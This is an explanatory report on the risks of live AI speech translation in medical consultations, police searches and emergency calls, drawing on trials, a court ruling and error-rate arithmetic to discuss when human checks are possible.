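# Overseeing AI output that is used before any human can check it

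## What does it mean for AI output to be used before anyone can check it?

Live AI interpretation software translates speech aloud during a conversation. A doctor speaks English into a phone, the phone says the sentence in Spanish or Burmese, and the patient replies the same way. Some clinicians already use it with patients whose language they do not speak. *Evaluating LingualAI* (Singh, Jaimes Garcia and colleagues, 2026), a trial of one such app, reports that about 25 million people in the United States alone speak English less than "very well". Oversight of AI usually means that a person approves an output before it takes effect, but in a live conversation people act on each sentence within seconds, before anyone has approved it. AI agents, which take actions such as running code or sending messages, raise a similar difficulty when they work faster than people can review.

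### One turn of a consultation

Suppose a doctor is prescribing a medicine that prevents headaches, and a phone app is translating for her patient. She says to take the medicine every morning, even without a headache, and finishes speaking after four seconds. The app needs a short silence to detect the end of the sentence, then transcribes her speech and translates it. At about six seconds, the phone starts to speak. By ten seconds, the patient has heard the instruction and nodded, and by twelve, the doctor has moved on to the blood test.

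These timings are illustrative, but real delays are similar. *Growing One's AI Tools* (2026) reports on four sessions with one self-built tool, in which the median time from the speaker's pause to the finished translation ranged from 1.5 to 2.5 seconds. Other systems do not wait for a pause. Google's *Fluid, natural voice translation with Gemini 3.5 Live Translate* describes a model that generates speech continuously and stays "just a few seconds behind the speaker". With such a model, the patient may start to hear a long instruction before the doctor has finished giving it.

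A wrong translation can harm a patient. In *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters*, Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues (2026) compared how the app and human interpreters translated recorded speech from real consultations. In one example, "Every morning even if you don't have a headache" became "If you don't have a headache every morning". The paper does not state whether the app or a human made the mistake, but it classes the error as clinically significant because it could confuse a patient about when to take the medicine. That confusion could change the patient's care or cause injury, and the patient may nod without noticing the mistake.

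### Use time, check time and the repair window

Three lengths of time determine what a check can do. Use time is how long it takes for a person or system to act on an output after it appears. Check time is how long a competent checker needs to judge whether the output is right. The repair window is the period after that action when people can still prevent or undo the harm.

The use time *u* and the check time *c* are both measured from the moment the output appears, and the repair window *r* begins at use. A check can come before use only if *c* < *u*. A slower check can still help if it ends before the repair window closes (*c* < *u* + *r*) with enough time left to make the correction.

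In the consultation, the first condition almost inevitably fails. A checker who knows both languages has to hear the whole translation and compare it with what the doctor said, while the patient hears the same words at the same moment and only has to react. A clinic could satisfy the condition by holding the audio back until the checker approved it, which would lengthen the use time. But the clinic would then need a bilingual person to follow the whole conversation, and that person could do the interpreting instead.

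One sentence can have several uses, each with its own use time. The patient nods within a second but may not take the first tablet until the next morning. The use time for the tablet is most of a day, so a reviewer who listened to a recording that afternoon could catch the error and telephone the patient. If the garbled sentence was instead a question about allergies and an injection follows a minute later, the use time is a minute and the repair window may be close to zero.

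### Speed and language

Besides having too little time to check the translation, the doctor and patient could not judge it even with an hour to spare, because neither knows both languages. Checking it means comparing what the doctor said with what the phone produced, and each of them understands only one of the two. Deng, Mehandru and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond General Purpose Machine Translation*, interviewed 20 American clinicians about this. One, a surgeon in obstetrics and gynaecology, used Google Translate only for Spanish, to find or confirm a word, because the surgeon knew enough Spanish to see whether the answer was right.

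People who cannot check a translation's meaning tend to judge it by how it sounds. *Translation in the Hands of Many* (Savoldi, Ramponi and colleagues, 2025) reviews research in which fluent wording and smooth dialogue gave users a false sense that a translation was reliable. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (Carpuat, Asscher and colleagues, 2025) cites a related finding that awkward wording reduces trust in a system more than wrong meaning does, though wrong meaning can mislead people more. Something similar may happen in clinics. Feinberg and colleagues cite research on spoken machine translation in which health professionals thought they had achieved their goal in over 80% of consultations, yet were satisfied with the quality of communication in only 54%. Both figures are self-reported and neither measures accuracy, but they suggest that clinicians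 can sense that something went wrong without being able to identify it.

Written text removes the first obstacle and makes the second manageable. Kokorelias, Metersky and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond translation*, contrast conversations, which need interpreting immediately, with discharge instructions, the sheet a patient takes home from hospital, which staff can translate, review and correct. Deng and colleagues recount an earlier test in which Google Translate turned an instruction to "hold" a kidney medicine until speaking to the doctor into a Chinese instruction to keep taking it. A bilingual reviewer would probably catch that error in a minute or two, and the sheet can wait that long. The review need not use up much of the time that machine translation saves. Briva-Iglesias (2026), in *Artificial intelligence language technologies in multilingual healthcare*, reports evidence that a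 human editing a machine's draft can match or beat professional translation alone, and do so substantially faster.

People sometimes skip a check they have time for. In 2017, Facebook's software translated a Palestinian man's "good morning" as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (rpstranslations, 2026), a post on a working interpreter's blog, reports that no Arabic-speaking officer had read the original before the arrest. Reading it would have taken an Arabic speaker a few seconds. A rule that someone must check the translation would address that kind of failure, but it would not help the doctor and patient, who have nobody to check it.

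### The car search in Kansas

*United States v. Cruz-Zamora*, a June 2018 ruling by the US District Court for the District of Kansas, describes in unusual detail a case of someone acting at once on output that nobody present could judge. At about 3 a.m. on 21 September 2017, state trooper Ryan Wolting stopped Omar Cruz-Zamora, who spoke very limited English. Wolting spoke no Spanish, so he typed questions into Google Translate on his in-car laptop, and Cruz-Zamora read the Spanish off the screen and answered.

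Wolting eventually asked to search the car. He testified that he typed "Can I search the car" or "Can I search your car", and pointed to his eyes and then to the vehicle. Google Translate translated the first version into Spanish as *¿Puedo buscar el auto?*, which it translates back into English as "Can I find the car?" Cruz-Zamora answered "yeah, yeah, go". Wolting searched the car and found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine.

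The court suppressed the evidence. Consent to a search must be "unequivocal and specific", but the recording showed a confused man. An interpreter who reviewed it counted nine times when he said he did not understand. The prosecution invoked the good-faith exception, under which a court may admit evidence from an unlawful search if the officer reasonably relied on someone else's mistake. The judge accepted that an officer might reasonably use Google Translate to learn a name or a destination. He held that relying on it for consent to an otherwise illegal search was unreasonable, especially when the officer had better options.

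The question was on a screen and Wolting could have taken longer over it, but more time would hardly have helped, because he admitted that he could not verify the Spanish. He said he went by whether the answers seemed "appropriate", and a driver who guesses at the question can still give plausible answers.

The later check was also weak. Nobody had kept a record of what Wolting typed, so the court could not establish which question Cruz-Zamora had answered, even with evidence from two professional interpreters. The court could still undo the legal effect of the search nearly nine months later, but few clinical mistakes can be corrected after that long.

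The prosecution also argued that an officer who doesn't speak Spanish could never tell whether an interpretation was accurate, whether it came from Google or a person. This seems right about what the officer can know. A Texas court had already accepted an officer's reliance on Google Translate for almost the same phrase. In that case, though, the officer had first asked in English, and the driver responded by opening the boot, which was some evidence of understanding that did not depend on the translation. The Kansas court found nothing comparable in what Cruz-Zamora did.

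A later case from Pennsylvania comes closer to live interpretation. According to rpstranslations, a trooper and a driver passed a phone back and forth and spoke into it. In December 2021, an appeal court upheld the suppression of what the trooper found. The trooper had Spanish consent forms in his vehicle that had been professionally translated, but he did not use them.

### What a qualified interpreter does

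The answer to the prosecution's argument is that a human interpreter can tell whether the translation is right, even if the officer or the doctor cannot. A qualified interpreter has tested language skills and training in interpreting. The standard is not always high. The interpreters Feinberg and colleagues used had shown fluency in both languages and completed a four-week course, but none held the national certification.

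Besides rendering words, interpreters learn to manage ambiguity and clear up misunderstandings, as Feinberg and colleagues describe. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT, Google Translate, and UD Talk for Chinese-to-Japanese Translation* adds that they clarify medical information and mediate cultural differences. An interpreter unsure whether "every morning" refers to the tablets or the headaches can stop and ask the doctor. In the patrol car, an interpreter would have known that the trooper wanted to look inside the vehicle, and would have asked again after a puzzled reply. Interpreters do much of the checking before they speak, because they are competent to judge the sentences they produce.

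Interpreters make errors too, and clinicians have ways of looking for them. The clinicians Deng and colleagues interviewed would ask an interpreter to repeat back what the patient had just heard, watch the patient's face, and notice when a long exchange with the patient came back as a short English answer. They also used teach-back, in which the patient repeats the plan in his or her own words, but when software translates, those words come back through the same software.

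### Why people use the software anyway

Clinicians often have no interpreter available. A family physician told Deng and colleagues about using Google Translate "out of sheer desperation" on ward rounds at six in the morning, after 15 minutes on hold for an interpreter of a less common language. Singh and colleagues describe access to interpreters as limited in primary care, in rural areas and wherever time is short. A relative, sometimes a child, usually fills in. This is not a safe baseline, because untrained interpreters make clinically consequential errors more often than professionals do, according to research that Feinberg and colleagues cite.

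Scarcity is only part of the explanation. *Interpretation Services in a Canadian Emergency Department* (Jimal, Chaplin and Walker, 2022) covers six years of records at a hospital centre that had a telephone interpreting service. Patients with limited English made 37,500 visits, and staff used the service in 118 of them, or 0.31%. Some of the other patients may have had a bilingual nurse or enough English to manage. Still, the figure is so low that the effort of using an interpreter must be part of the reason, and translating with a phone already in the clinician's pocket takes very little effort.

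Some public service staff began using machine translation before their institutions had decided whether to adopt it. In a survey of 2,520 British public service professionals that Carpuat and colleagues cite, 33% had used it at work, most of them in health and social care. Few had any formal training for it, and many relied on their own devices and on public tools. Hospitals are now following. St James's in Dublin, which booked interpreters 9,382 times in one year, is reportedly looking for a technological solution (*St James's Hospital seeking tech solution after hiring interpreters 9,382 times*, Carlow Nationalist, 2026). In Melbourne, Monash Health, where 45% of patients do not speak English at home, is the site of a trial of live translation in ten languages (Lagonsin, *Monash Health trials Heidi AI translation in hospitals*, 2026).

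So the fair comparison is often between the software and a long wait, a relative who interprets, or no interpretation at all. Whether the software is the better choice depends on the consequences of a mistake, and clinicians already make that judgement case by case. Clinicians in Deng and colleagues' study would call an interpreter to obtain consent but were readier to use Google Translate for a medical history. "Nobody would back me up for the Google Translate", a kidney specialist said of consent. The distinction seems to follow liability more closely than danger, since mistranslating a medical history can also be dangerous, for example when a patient mentions an allergy.

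### Four safeguards

If nobody can approve each sentence before the patient hears it, protection has to come at some other point. A confidence signal is a score, label or highlight that appears with the output and shows the user how likely the translation is to be right. In back-translation, the software then translates its output back into the original language so that the speaker can compare it with what they said. In a handover, a human takes over the conversation from the machine. In monitoring, people or programs watch many outputs as they occur or review them afterwards, without approving each one first.

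## How does live AI interpretation work, and how often does it get the meaning wrong?

All four safeguards have to deal with the software's mistakes, some of which are much easier to notice than others. A patient will probably object to nonsense but has no reason to object to a clear sentence that gives the wrong dose. Whether a mistake produces nonsense or a clear but wrong sentence depends partly on where in the software it arose.

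### From the microphone to the loudspeaker

LingualAI, the app that Singh and colleagues tested, processes each sentence in a chain of five stages, which engineers call a cascade. It records the speaker's voice, and a speech recogniser converts the recording into text in the same language. The third stage corrects that text, using the earlier conversation and a medical vocabulary that clinicians can add unusual terms to. A translation model then puts the corrected text into the other language, and a speech synthesiser reads it out.

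Each stage works on whatever the previous one produced. Suppose a doctor says "take fifteen milligrams at night" while a trolley rattles past, and the recogniser outputs "fifty". The sentence still makes sense, so the correction stage might catch the mistake only if the usual dose had come up earlier in the conversation. Otherwise the translation model translates "fifty" accurately and the synthesiser pronounces it clearly, so the patient hears no trace of the noise that caused the mistake. Singh and colleagues list background noise (a particular problem on emergency lines), accents and unfinished sentences as likely causes of errors in the early stages.

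Small losses also add up along the chain. If recognition, translation and synthesis each preserved the meaning of 98% of sentences, and failed independently, the whole chain would preserve about 94%. Briva-Iglesias therefore argues for testing whole chains, since good scores for the separate parts do not guarantee a faithful result.

The translation stage can also fail when the transcript is perfect. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT, Google Translate, and UD Talk for Chinese-to-Japanese Translation* gives an example from a hospital in Taiwan, where a patient's relative stumbled over the Chinese for "kidney index", a measure of kidney function. The word for "index" begins with a character that also means "finger", and both Google Translate and UD Talk, a Japanese captioning app, produced a Japanese sentence about the patient's finger and "kidney index finger". A Japanese doctor would know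 from this sentence that something had gone wrong. In another example, a patient complained that his or her head felt heavy and foggy, and both programs translated this as a swollen head. A doctor might well look for swelling, because it is a plausible symptom.

ChatGPT translated both sentences sensibly. In its version of the first, however, the relative says someone had *told* them injections were out of the question, which is not in the Chinese. The addition is probably harmless here, but a model that can turn broken speech into a coherent sentence can also add things the speaker never said, and they will sound as natural as the rest.

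### Translating speech without a transcript

Some newer systems skip the transcript and convert the audio into a form that a large language model can translate directly. Some of these models output only text, while others, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni, can also output speech. *Streaming Speech-to-Text Translation with a SpeechLLM* (Parcollet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that this approach promises to avoid errors that build up between stages. It also gives the model access to tone of voice and hesitation, which a transcript leaves out, such as the doubt in a patient's voice when they say "yes" to a doctor.

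Published tests so far only partly support this promise. *Hearing to Translate* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues, 2025) compared six such models with 16 other systems, 12 of them cascades, across 13 language pairs and nine conditions that included noise, accents and hesitant speech. Cascades were the most reliable overall, though the newest direct models matched or beat them in some settings. Cascades also performed best in a 2025 competition for simultaneous translation, according to *MLLP-VRAIN UPV system for the IWSLT 2026 Simultaneous Speech Translation task* (2026). Papi and colleagues left out models with 32 billion parameters or more, so we can conclude little from their results about the largest commercial systems.

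Their tests also covered only written translations. *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models* (Koudounas, Futami and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the spoken output, using mostly recordings of people reading aloud. The best and worst designs differed by over 30% in how natural they sounded and how well they preserved the speaker's voice, but by only a few points in translation quality. A clinic that chose its software by how natural it sounds would therefore learn little about whether the patient gets the right instructions.

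The transcript is also useful for oversight because it is in a language the speaker can read. LingualAI displays it on the screen, so a doctor who glances down and sees "fifty" can correct the dose. This catches only recognition errors, and only if the doctor looks. It would not have caught the swollen head error, which came from a correct transcript. Still, it is one of the few checks available to someone who speaks only one language, and a direct model does not have to produce a transcript. The direct models that Koudounas and colleagues tested did produce text alongside their speech, but it was the translated text, which the doctor cannot read.

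### Delay and accuracy

Software that waits for the end of a sentence can use the whole sentence to translate, but makes everyone wait. LingualAI took an average of 9.7 seconds per message from audio input to spoken output. Singh and colleagues describe this as within the typical pause in a conversation, though it seems longer than that. Software that starts earlier is faster but sometimes has to produce words before it has the information they depend on.

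Differences in word order make live interpretation difficult. In Japanese, the verb comes at the end of the sentence and includes the "not". A patient who says *mune no itami wa arimasen* ("I have no chest pain") mentions the chest pain first and denies it only with the last syllables. In English, the "no" comes before "chest pain". Software that starts translating after the first few words has to either wait or predict whether the patient will confirm or deny the pain.

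*STACL* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2018) introduced wait-*k*, a simple rule for managing the delay. The software reads *k* words of the original, produces one word of translation, and then produces one more for each word it reads. Under wait-3, the first translated word comes after three words of the original, the second after four, and so on. When the original ends, the software produces the rest of the translation without waiting.

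They also introduced a measure of delay, Average Lagging:

AL = (1/*T*) × Σ [*g*(*i*) − (*i* − 1)/*r*], summed over *i* = 1, …, *T*

Here *g*(*i*) is the number of original words the software has read before it produces translated word *i*, and *r* is the length of the translation divided by the length of the original. *T* is the position of the first translated word that the software produces after reading the whole original. An ideal translator, exactly in step with the speaker, would have read (*i* − 1)/*r* original words by the time it produced word *i*. The formula gives the average number of words by which the software trails that ideal translator.

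For a ten-word sentence with a ten-word translation, *r* = 1. Under wait-3, *g*(1) = 3, *g*(2) = 4, and *g*(8) = 10, so *T* = 8. Every term in the sum equals 3, so the average is also 3. A 20-word Chinese sentence might have a 25-word English translation, a typical ratio for that pair. The software still produces only one English word for each Chinese word, so it falls behind. Average Lagging rises to 4.7, and eight English words remain when the speaker stops. Average Lagging counts only the first of those eight, on the reasoning that software can display them instantly, but a synthetic voice would need about three seconds to say them.

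Waiting longer improves the translation. In Chinese-to-English tests, Ma and colleagues scored the output from 0 to 100 on how closely it matched human translations. The score rose from 34.1 with wait-1 to 36.7 with wait-3 and 41.0 with wait-9, compared with 43.2 when the model had the full sentence. In one example, a Chinese sentence ending in the word for "concerned" reported how American authorities felt about a missing Saudi journalist. The wait-3 model produced "concerned" before reaching that word, presumably because officials usually are concerned when someone is missing. When the researchers changed the last word to "dissatisfied", the wait-3 model still produced "concerned", but the wait-5 model translated it correctly.

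Bilingual speakers then checked 100 sentences in each direction. With wait-3, a third of the Chinese-to-English translations contained at least one word that the model predicted before reading its source, and 55% of those words were right. From English to Chinese, where whole clauses change places, half of the translations did, and only 19% of the predicted words were right. These were 2018 models, and current ones would predict better. But no model can tell from the first half of a sentence whether a particular patient is about to say that he has chest pain or that he doesn't.

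Real speech is also less regular than text. Parcollet and colleagues explain that a wait-*k* system for speech counts fixed lengths of audio instead of words. If the microphone opens a few seconds before the doctor begins, the system has to produce words nobody has said. If the doctor hesitates, it adds unnecessary words, and if the doctor speaks fast, it falls behind and starts leaving phrases out. Their own model decides after each piece of audio, typically 0.64 seconds long, whether to produce a word or wait for more. It had a delay of only one to two seconds and came close to the quality of a model that heard the complete sentence. *Language-free Experience at Expo 2025 Osaka* (2026) describes a system for the expo that translates in short, meaningful chunks.

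Published delays like these may be shorter than the delays patients would experience. *Better Late Than Never* (Polák, Papi and colleagues, 2025) found that common measures of delay ranked the same systems in substantially different orders. Much of the inconsistency came from tests that cut the recordings into sentences beforehand and let each system finish its translation instantly at the cut. In a conversation, the software has to detect that the sentence has ended, which took about half a second in the paper's example. *All In Good Time* (2026) points out that the usual measures also don't account for which original word each translated word depends on, so a system can get a negative delay by inserting extra words. For a doctor and patient, a more useful measure may be how long the phone keeps talking after the speaker has stopped, which *NaturalFlow* (2026) reports as the "end offset".

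### Why speech cannot be quietly revised

Captions can avoid the dilemma because software can display a provisional translation at once and revise it when the rest of the sentence arrives. For example, "the authorities are concerned" becomes "the authorities are dissatisfied". The flicker is distracting, and many researchers now work on systems that never revise. A reader who has looked away may also miss the change. But the right words end up on the screen without anyone having to interrupt the conversation.

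A loudspeaker cannot do this. Once the patient has heard "fifty", the software can only say something more, such as "correction: fifteen, not fifty". The patient then has to work out which earlier words the correction replaces, and may already have answered a question that the doctor never asked. The correction also delays the next sentence, so the software falls further behind. An app could show a corrected caption alongside the audio, but that helps only a patient who is looking at the screen and can read it.

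So starting early, which works for captions, is riskier for speech. A developer can make the software wait longer before it speaks, which slows the conversation, or accept that it will sometimes say things that the rest of the speaker's sentence contradicts.

### LingualAI against certified interpreters

Singh and colleagues compared LingualAI with two certified interpreters. They wrote three short scripts for consultations with an ear, nose and throat specialist, 33 lines in total, and recorded native English and Spanish speakers acting them out. LingualAI and the interpreters translated the recordings, and nine bilingual clinicians rated the translated audio on 5-point scales. The clinicians weren't told which translations were LingualAI's, although the synthetic voice may have revealed it.

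The researchers used a non-inferiority test to determine whether the app was worse than the interpreters by less than a margin they had set in advance, here 0.30 points. To pass, the app needed both the average difference and the upper end of its confidence interval, which allows for chance in a small sample, to be below 0.30.

The app trailed by 0.07 points on terminology (upper end 0.18) and by 0.13 on meaning (upper end 0.23), so it passed on both. It also passed on completeness. It failed on clarity, where it trailed by 0.50, and did worst on fluency, where it trailed by 1.13. The clinicians were 0.61 points less confident about using the app's translation clinically. These results suggest that software can sound noticeably worse than an interpreter while conveying nearly the same content, at least with a script in English and Spanish.

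The raters did not agree closely. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Only four clinicians rated the third scenario, and the researchers had not trained them to apply the scale in the same way. Most ratings were also 5 out of 5, and so little variation can lower alpha.

An average can also hide a rare but serious error, which is a bigger problem for judging safety. Suppose the interpreters translate every line perfectly and score 5. The app does the same on 19 lines out of 20 but reverses the meaning of the other, which scores 1. Its average is then 4.8, only 0.20 behind and inside the margin, though with so few lines the confidence interval might still have revealed the problem. Singh and colleagues reviewed the recordings and traced most of the remaining faults to delivery, so there is no sign that this happened. But the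 headline result alone does not rule out a harmful error in one line out of 20.

UTHealth Houston both developed the app and ran the trial. Singh and colleagues do not recommend replacing interpreters, and they cite an earlier comparison in which none of three commercial apps was judged suitable for safe two-way conversation.

### Google Translate and real doctors' speech

Feinberg and colleagues counted errors instead of averaging ratings. They took 14 passages of doctors' speech from recorded outpatient consultations, including each "um" and false start. The passages averaged 78.5 words. Google Translate's voice mode and trained interpreters translated each passage into six languages. Professional translators who had not seen the originals translated the results back into English for the researchers to compare. A clinician who did not know which translations came from the app then decided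 whether the errors could affect care.

One doctor explained autoimmune disease as "when like the body attacks itself". One translation turned this into advice about "self-prevention" and omitted the autoimmune disease. Clinically significant errors appeared in 28 of the app's 84 translated passages (33.3%) and four of the interpreters' 84 (4.8%).

| Language | Google Translate: passages with a clinically significant error (of 14) | Interpreters (of 14) |
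|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 2 | 0 |
| Vietnamese | 2 | 1 |
| Amharic | 4 | 3 |
| Arabic | 5 | 0 |
| Swahili | 7 | 0 |
| Burmese | 8 | 0 |

The app's error rate was 14.3% for Spanish and Vietnamese combined and 42.9% for the other four languages. Most of the interpreters' errors were in Amharic, where a single interpreter did hardly better than the app. In the other five languages, interpreters made one clinically significant error in 70 passages and the app made 24. The quality of human interpretation a clinic gets evidently depends on the individual interpreter.

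The app and the interpreters were not tested under quite the same conditions. The interpreters listened to the original recordings, but an investigator read the passages aloud into an iPhone for the app. This removed the noise of the consulting room and the doctors' own accents, which probably improved the app's results. The length of the passages may have made its results worse, because a doctor using an app might speak in stretches shorter than 78 words, which the software may translate better. The interpreters were also at a disadvantage because they could not ask what the doctor meant, as they would in a clinic.

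The paper also reports its test statistics inconsistently. For the difference in linguistic errors, the abstract gives 19.78 and the results section gives 7.12. For clinical errors, the figures are 45.07 and 24.00. The results section names the test as McNemar's, which compares paired outcomes. Its statistic cannot exceed the difference between the two error counts, which was 11 for linguistic errors (28 against 17) and 24 for clinical errors (28 against 4), so the abstract's figures cannot be right for that test. The results section's figures fit the counts and are still statistically significant.

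Another oddity is that the Burmese results list eight clinically wrong passages from the app but only four linguistically wrong ones, although the clinician reviewed only passages that the researchers had already marked as wrong. Perhaps the linguistic column leaves out passages they marked as only partly wrong. The gap between the app and the interpreters is still large, but these oddities are a reason not to rely on the exact percentages.

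### What a language model adds

Other software may translate more accurately than Google Translate. The Chinese-to-Japanese study compared it with UD Talk and with ChatGPT, running OpenAI's GPT-4o model, on transcripts of 20 real consultations in heart and lung clinics. Eight medical interpreters rated 40 exchanges for accuracy on a scale of 0 to 5. The median score was 5 for ChatGPT and 2 for each of the other two programs.

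The difference is striking, but it is not an error rate, because an investigator chose the 40 exchanges from 2,450 after excluding any that all three programs translated identically. ChatGPT also received more help than the others. Its instructions named the type of clinic and identified each speaker as a doctor, patient, relative or nurse, which probably makes "kidney index" easier to interpret. The researchers typed the transcripts into ChatGPT and Google Translate, so the study did not test either program on speech. An assistant read the transcripts aloud to UD Talk.

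UD Talk's translation is based mainly on Google's technology, so comparing its translations with Google's shows roughly how much speech recognition changed the result. The two were identical for 97% of exchanges in the lung clinic and 75% in the heart clinic, so recognition seems to have made little difference in the lung clinic and rather more in the heart clinic. These results are for one person reading clearly, and the study doesn't show what would happen with a breathless patient and two relatives talking at once.

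The paper's results table gives UD Talk the high satisfaction scores that the text assigns to ChatGPT. The text is probably correct, since it matches the accuracy ratings and the raters' stated preferences. GPT-4o is no longer a leading model, so current software might do even better.

### Whether people could use the result

Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues (2026), in *OUVIA*, tested how well people understood translated requests, which is closer to what a patient needs from a translation. English speakers recorded short requests, some medical and some everyday, and one of four systems translated each into written Portuguese. A Portuguese speaker answered up to ten questions about the translation, and a bilingual checker marked the answers. The English speakers then learned the results and rated their satisfaction, trust and willingness to use the translation in real life.

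Across 1,738 of these interactions, they rated only about half of the translations as usable, meaning an average of at least 4 out of 5. The share was 66% for white Americans, 49% for Black Americans and 43% for native Hindi speakers. The bilingual checkers also gave lower marks to translations of the Hindi speakers' requests, so stricter judging alone does not explain the difference. But when the researchers adjusted for the translation system, the topic and the speakers' initial ratings, the differences in usability between the language groups were no longer statistically significant by themselves.

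The speakers had also rated each translation before they learned how well the Portuguese speaker had understood it, which is the only kind of judgment a doctor can make during a live consultation. These first ratings were higher than their later ones in every group, and the Hindi speakers' ratings fell the most, from 3.76 to 3.35. People who could not read Portuguese had therefore been too optimistic, especially in the group that received the worst translations.

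Medical requests scored somewhat better than everyday ones. The one cascade system beat two of the three direct models, which is consistent with what Papi and colleagues found. The number of questions that the Portuguese speakers answered correctly predicted usability better than automatic quality scores did, which suggests that people care mainly about whether the important facts get through. The recordings were clean and the speakers read from prepared text, so Attanasio and colleagues think their results may be optimistic.

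### Why the results differ

One study found that AI conveyed meaning nearly as well as a human interpreter, and another found a clinically significant error in a third of passages. The studies differ in almost every way that could affect their results.

| Study | What the software received | Languages | Software | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Actors speaking scripted lines | English and Spanish, both ways | LingualAI | Average rating per line |
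| Feinberg and colleagues | Doctors' real words, re-read by an investigator | English into six languages | Google Translate voice mode | Passages of about 78 words with a clinically significant error |
| The Chinese-to-Japanese study | Transcripts of real consultations, typed or read aloud | Chinese into Japanese | ChatGPT, Google Translate, UD Talk | Median rating of 40 selected exchanges |
| Attanasio and colleagues | Prepared requests, read aloud by volunteers | English into Portuguese | Three direct models and one cascade | Translations that the speaker would use |

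The two studies' results may look different partly because they score different lengths of text. A 78-word passage offers many more chances for error than a single line of dialogue. In Spanish, the only language both Singh and Feinberg tested, Google Translate made a clinically significant error in two of 14 passages. If errors are spread evenly, that is about 2% for every ten words, so about 4% of 20-word lines would contain an error. Even if each of those lines scored only 1 out of 5, the average would fall by about 0.16 points, close to the gap of 0.13 that Singh and colleagues measured for meaning. The two results are therefore compatible, and LingualAI could have passed its test whether or not it is much safer than Google Translate.

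Accuracy also varies by language. Briva-Iglesias cites a test of written discharge instructions in which machine translation was non-inferior to professional translation in adequacy and error severity for Spanish, but not for Chinese, Vietnamese or Somali. The usual explanation is that developers have less text and speech to train on in languages such as Burmese and Swahili. But widely spoken languages can also get poor results. In a 2021 test of drug instructions described in the Chinese-to-Japanese study, Google Translate was accurate 77% of the time in Chinese, 54% in Arabic and 38% in Spanish. A clinic therefore needs test results for its own software, in the languages its patients speak and on the kind of speech the software will interpret.

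The direction of translation matters too. Feinberg and colleagues tested only translations of what doctors say. Doctors can learn to speak in short, plain sentences for the software, but patients in pain can't reasonably be expected to, and the diagnosis depends on what patients say.

### How small error rates add up

A consultation contains many utterances, and one harmful error may be enough to cause injury. Suppose that 2% of utterances carry a harmful error and that errors are independent. The chance that a single utterance is free of harmful errors is 0.98. For 50 utterances it is 0.98 multiplied by itself 50 times, or about 0.36. The chance of at least one harmful error is therefore

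1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64

or 64%.

The 2% is illustrative, but it is close to what the figures from Feinberg and colleagues imply for a ten-word utterance in Spanish or Vietnamese. For the four less common languages, the same conversion gives roughly 7% per utterance, which raises the chance of at least one harmful error in 50 utterances to 97%. For human interpreters, it gives about 0.6% per utterance, or a 26% chance over 50 utterances. In a real conversation, though, interpreters could ask for clarification and correct themselves, which the study's recordings did not allow.

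Consultations can run well past fifty utterances. Those in the Chinese-to-Japanese study averaged 122.5, counting every speaker. If 2% of utterances were translated with a harmful error, a consultation of that length would have a 92% chance of containing at least one, though many of the utterances in the study were probably too short and simple to be translated that badly.

The weakest assumption is that errors are independent. Software that mistranslates the name of a drug will probably do so each time the doctor mentions it, and a recogniser that handles a patient's accent badly will do so throughout. If the overall rate is still 2% but errors come in groups of five, only about 18% of 50-utterance consultations would contain a harmful error, and those would contain several. Repeated errors might be easier to notice because the conversation stops making sense, but they might also be more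 convincing because the patient hears the same wrong drug name five times.

The software could make a harmful error in no more than about one in a thousand utterances if it were to keep the chance of any such error in 50 independent utterances below 5%. None of the four studies could have confirmed a rate that low. At that rate, researchers would expect only one or two harmful errors even in the largest study, which had 1,738 interactions.

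## What happens when emergency calls are interpreted by machine?

None of the accuracy tests described so far used emergency calls, where people act on the words sooner than in a clinic and have less chance to undo a mistake. American 911 call centres are adopting the software anyway. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports that 42% of them are using, piloting or evaluating some kind of AI. The 740 emergency staff surveyed named translation among the routine tasks AI should start with. In a survey described in Built In's *What the Future of Human-AI Collaboration Looks Like for Emergency Response*, 19% of the centres already using AI had adopted it for translation.

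### From the first words to the first chest compression

Suppose a woman who speaks only Vietnamese calls 911 because her husband has collapsed. The call-taker has to identify her language and then reach an interpreter. Monica Sanchez, the dispatch supervisor for Presidio County, says in StateScoop's *How AI-powered live audio translation helps one Texas 911 system respond faster* that dispatchers used to phone an outside service, enter a password and explain what they needed. She estimated that getting connected added at least a minute to each call, and by then the caller had often hung up or did not understand what they were waiting for.

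The call-taker then needs only the address and a rough idea of what has happened to send an ambulance, and asks more questions while it is on its way. If the husband is unconscious and not breathing normally, the call-taker tells the woman how to do chest compressions until the crew arrives.

Real calls show how quickly these steps follow one another. Sanko, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of Emergency Medical Dispatch Systems for Performance of Telecommunicator-Assisted Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, timed recordings of 597 calls about cardiac arrests in Los Angeles, 61 of them from people with limited English. These are the average times from early 2015:

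| Event | Callers proficient in English | Callers with limited English | What a translation error could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance sent | 55 seconds | 78 seconds | Send it to the wrong place |
| Call-taker suspects cardiac arrest | 73 seconds | 100 seconds | Delay or prevent instructions for chest compressions |
| First chest compression, if the call-taker gave instructions | 175 seconds | 224 seconds | Make the compressions late or ineffective |

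The address is the information used soonest, because the ambulance can leave within seconds of the caller giving it. A call-taker who discovers a mistake can redirect the crew by radio, but the minutes spent driving the wrong way are lost. Much of the trouble caused by language also involves the address. Call-takers had difficulty identifying it in 41% of calls from people with limited English, compared with 10% of other calls.

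A mistake about the type of emergency is often easier to repair, because a call-taker who is unsure can send the better-equipped crew. *The Need for More Prehospital Research on Language Barriers* (Tate, 2015) reviews a study in which calls with a language barrier more often needed a change of crew afterwards, usually to a less specialised one. That wastes an ambulance's time but rarely harms the patient who called. Cardiac arrest is the exception, because the patient needs chest compressions before any crew can arrive. Survival falls by 7–10% for each minute without resuscitation, according to *Experiences, challenges, and best practices of dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation* (Imbriaco, Galazzi and colleagues, 2025). At that rate, the 49-second gap in the bottom row of the table would reduce survival by 6–8%.

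### Is an interpreter worth the wait?

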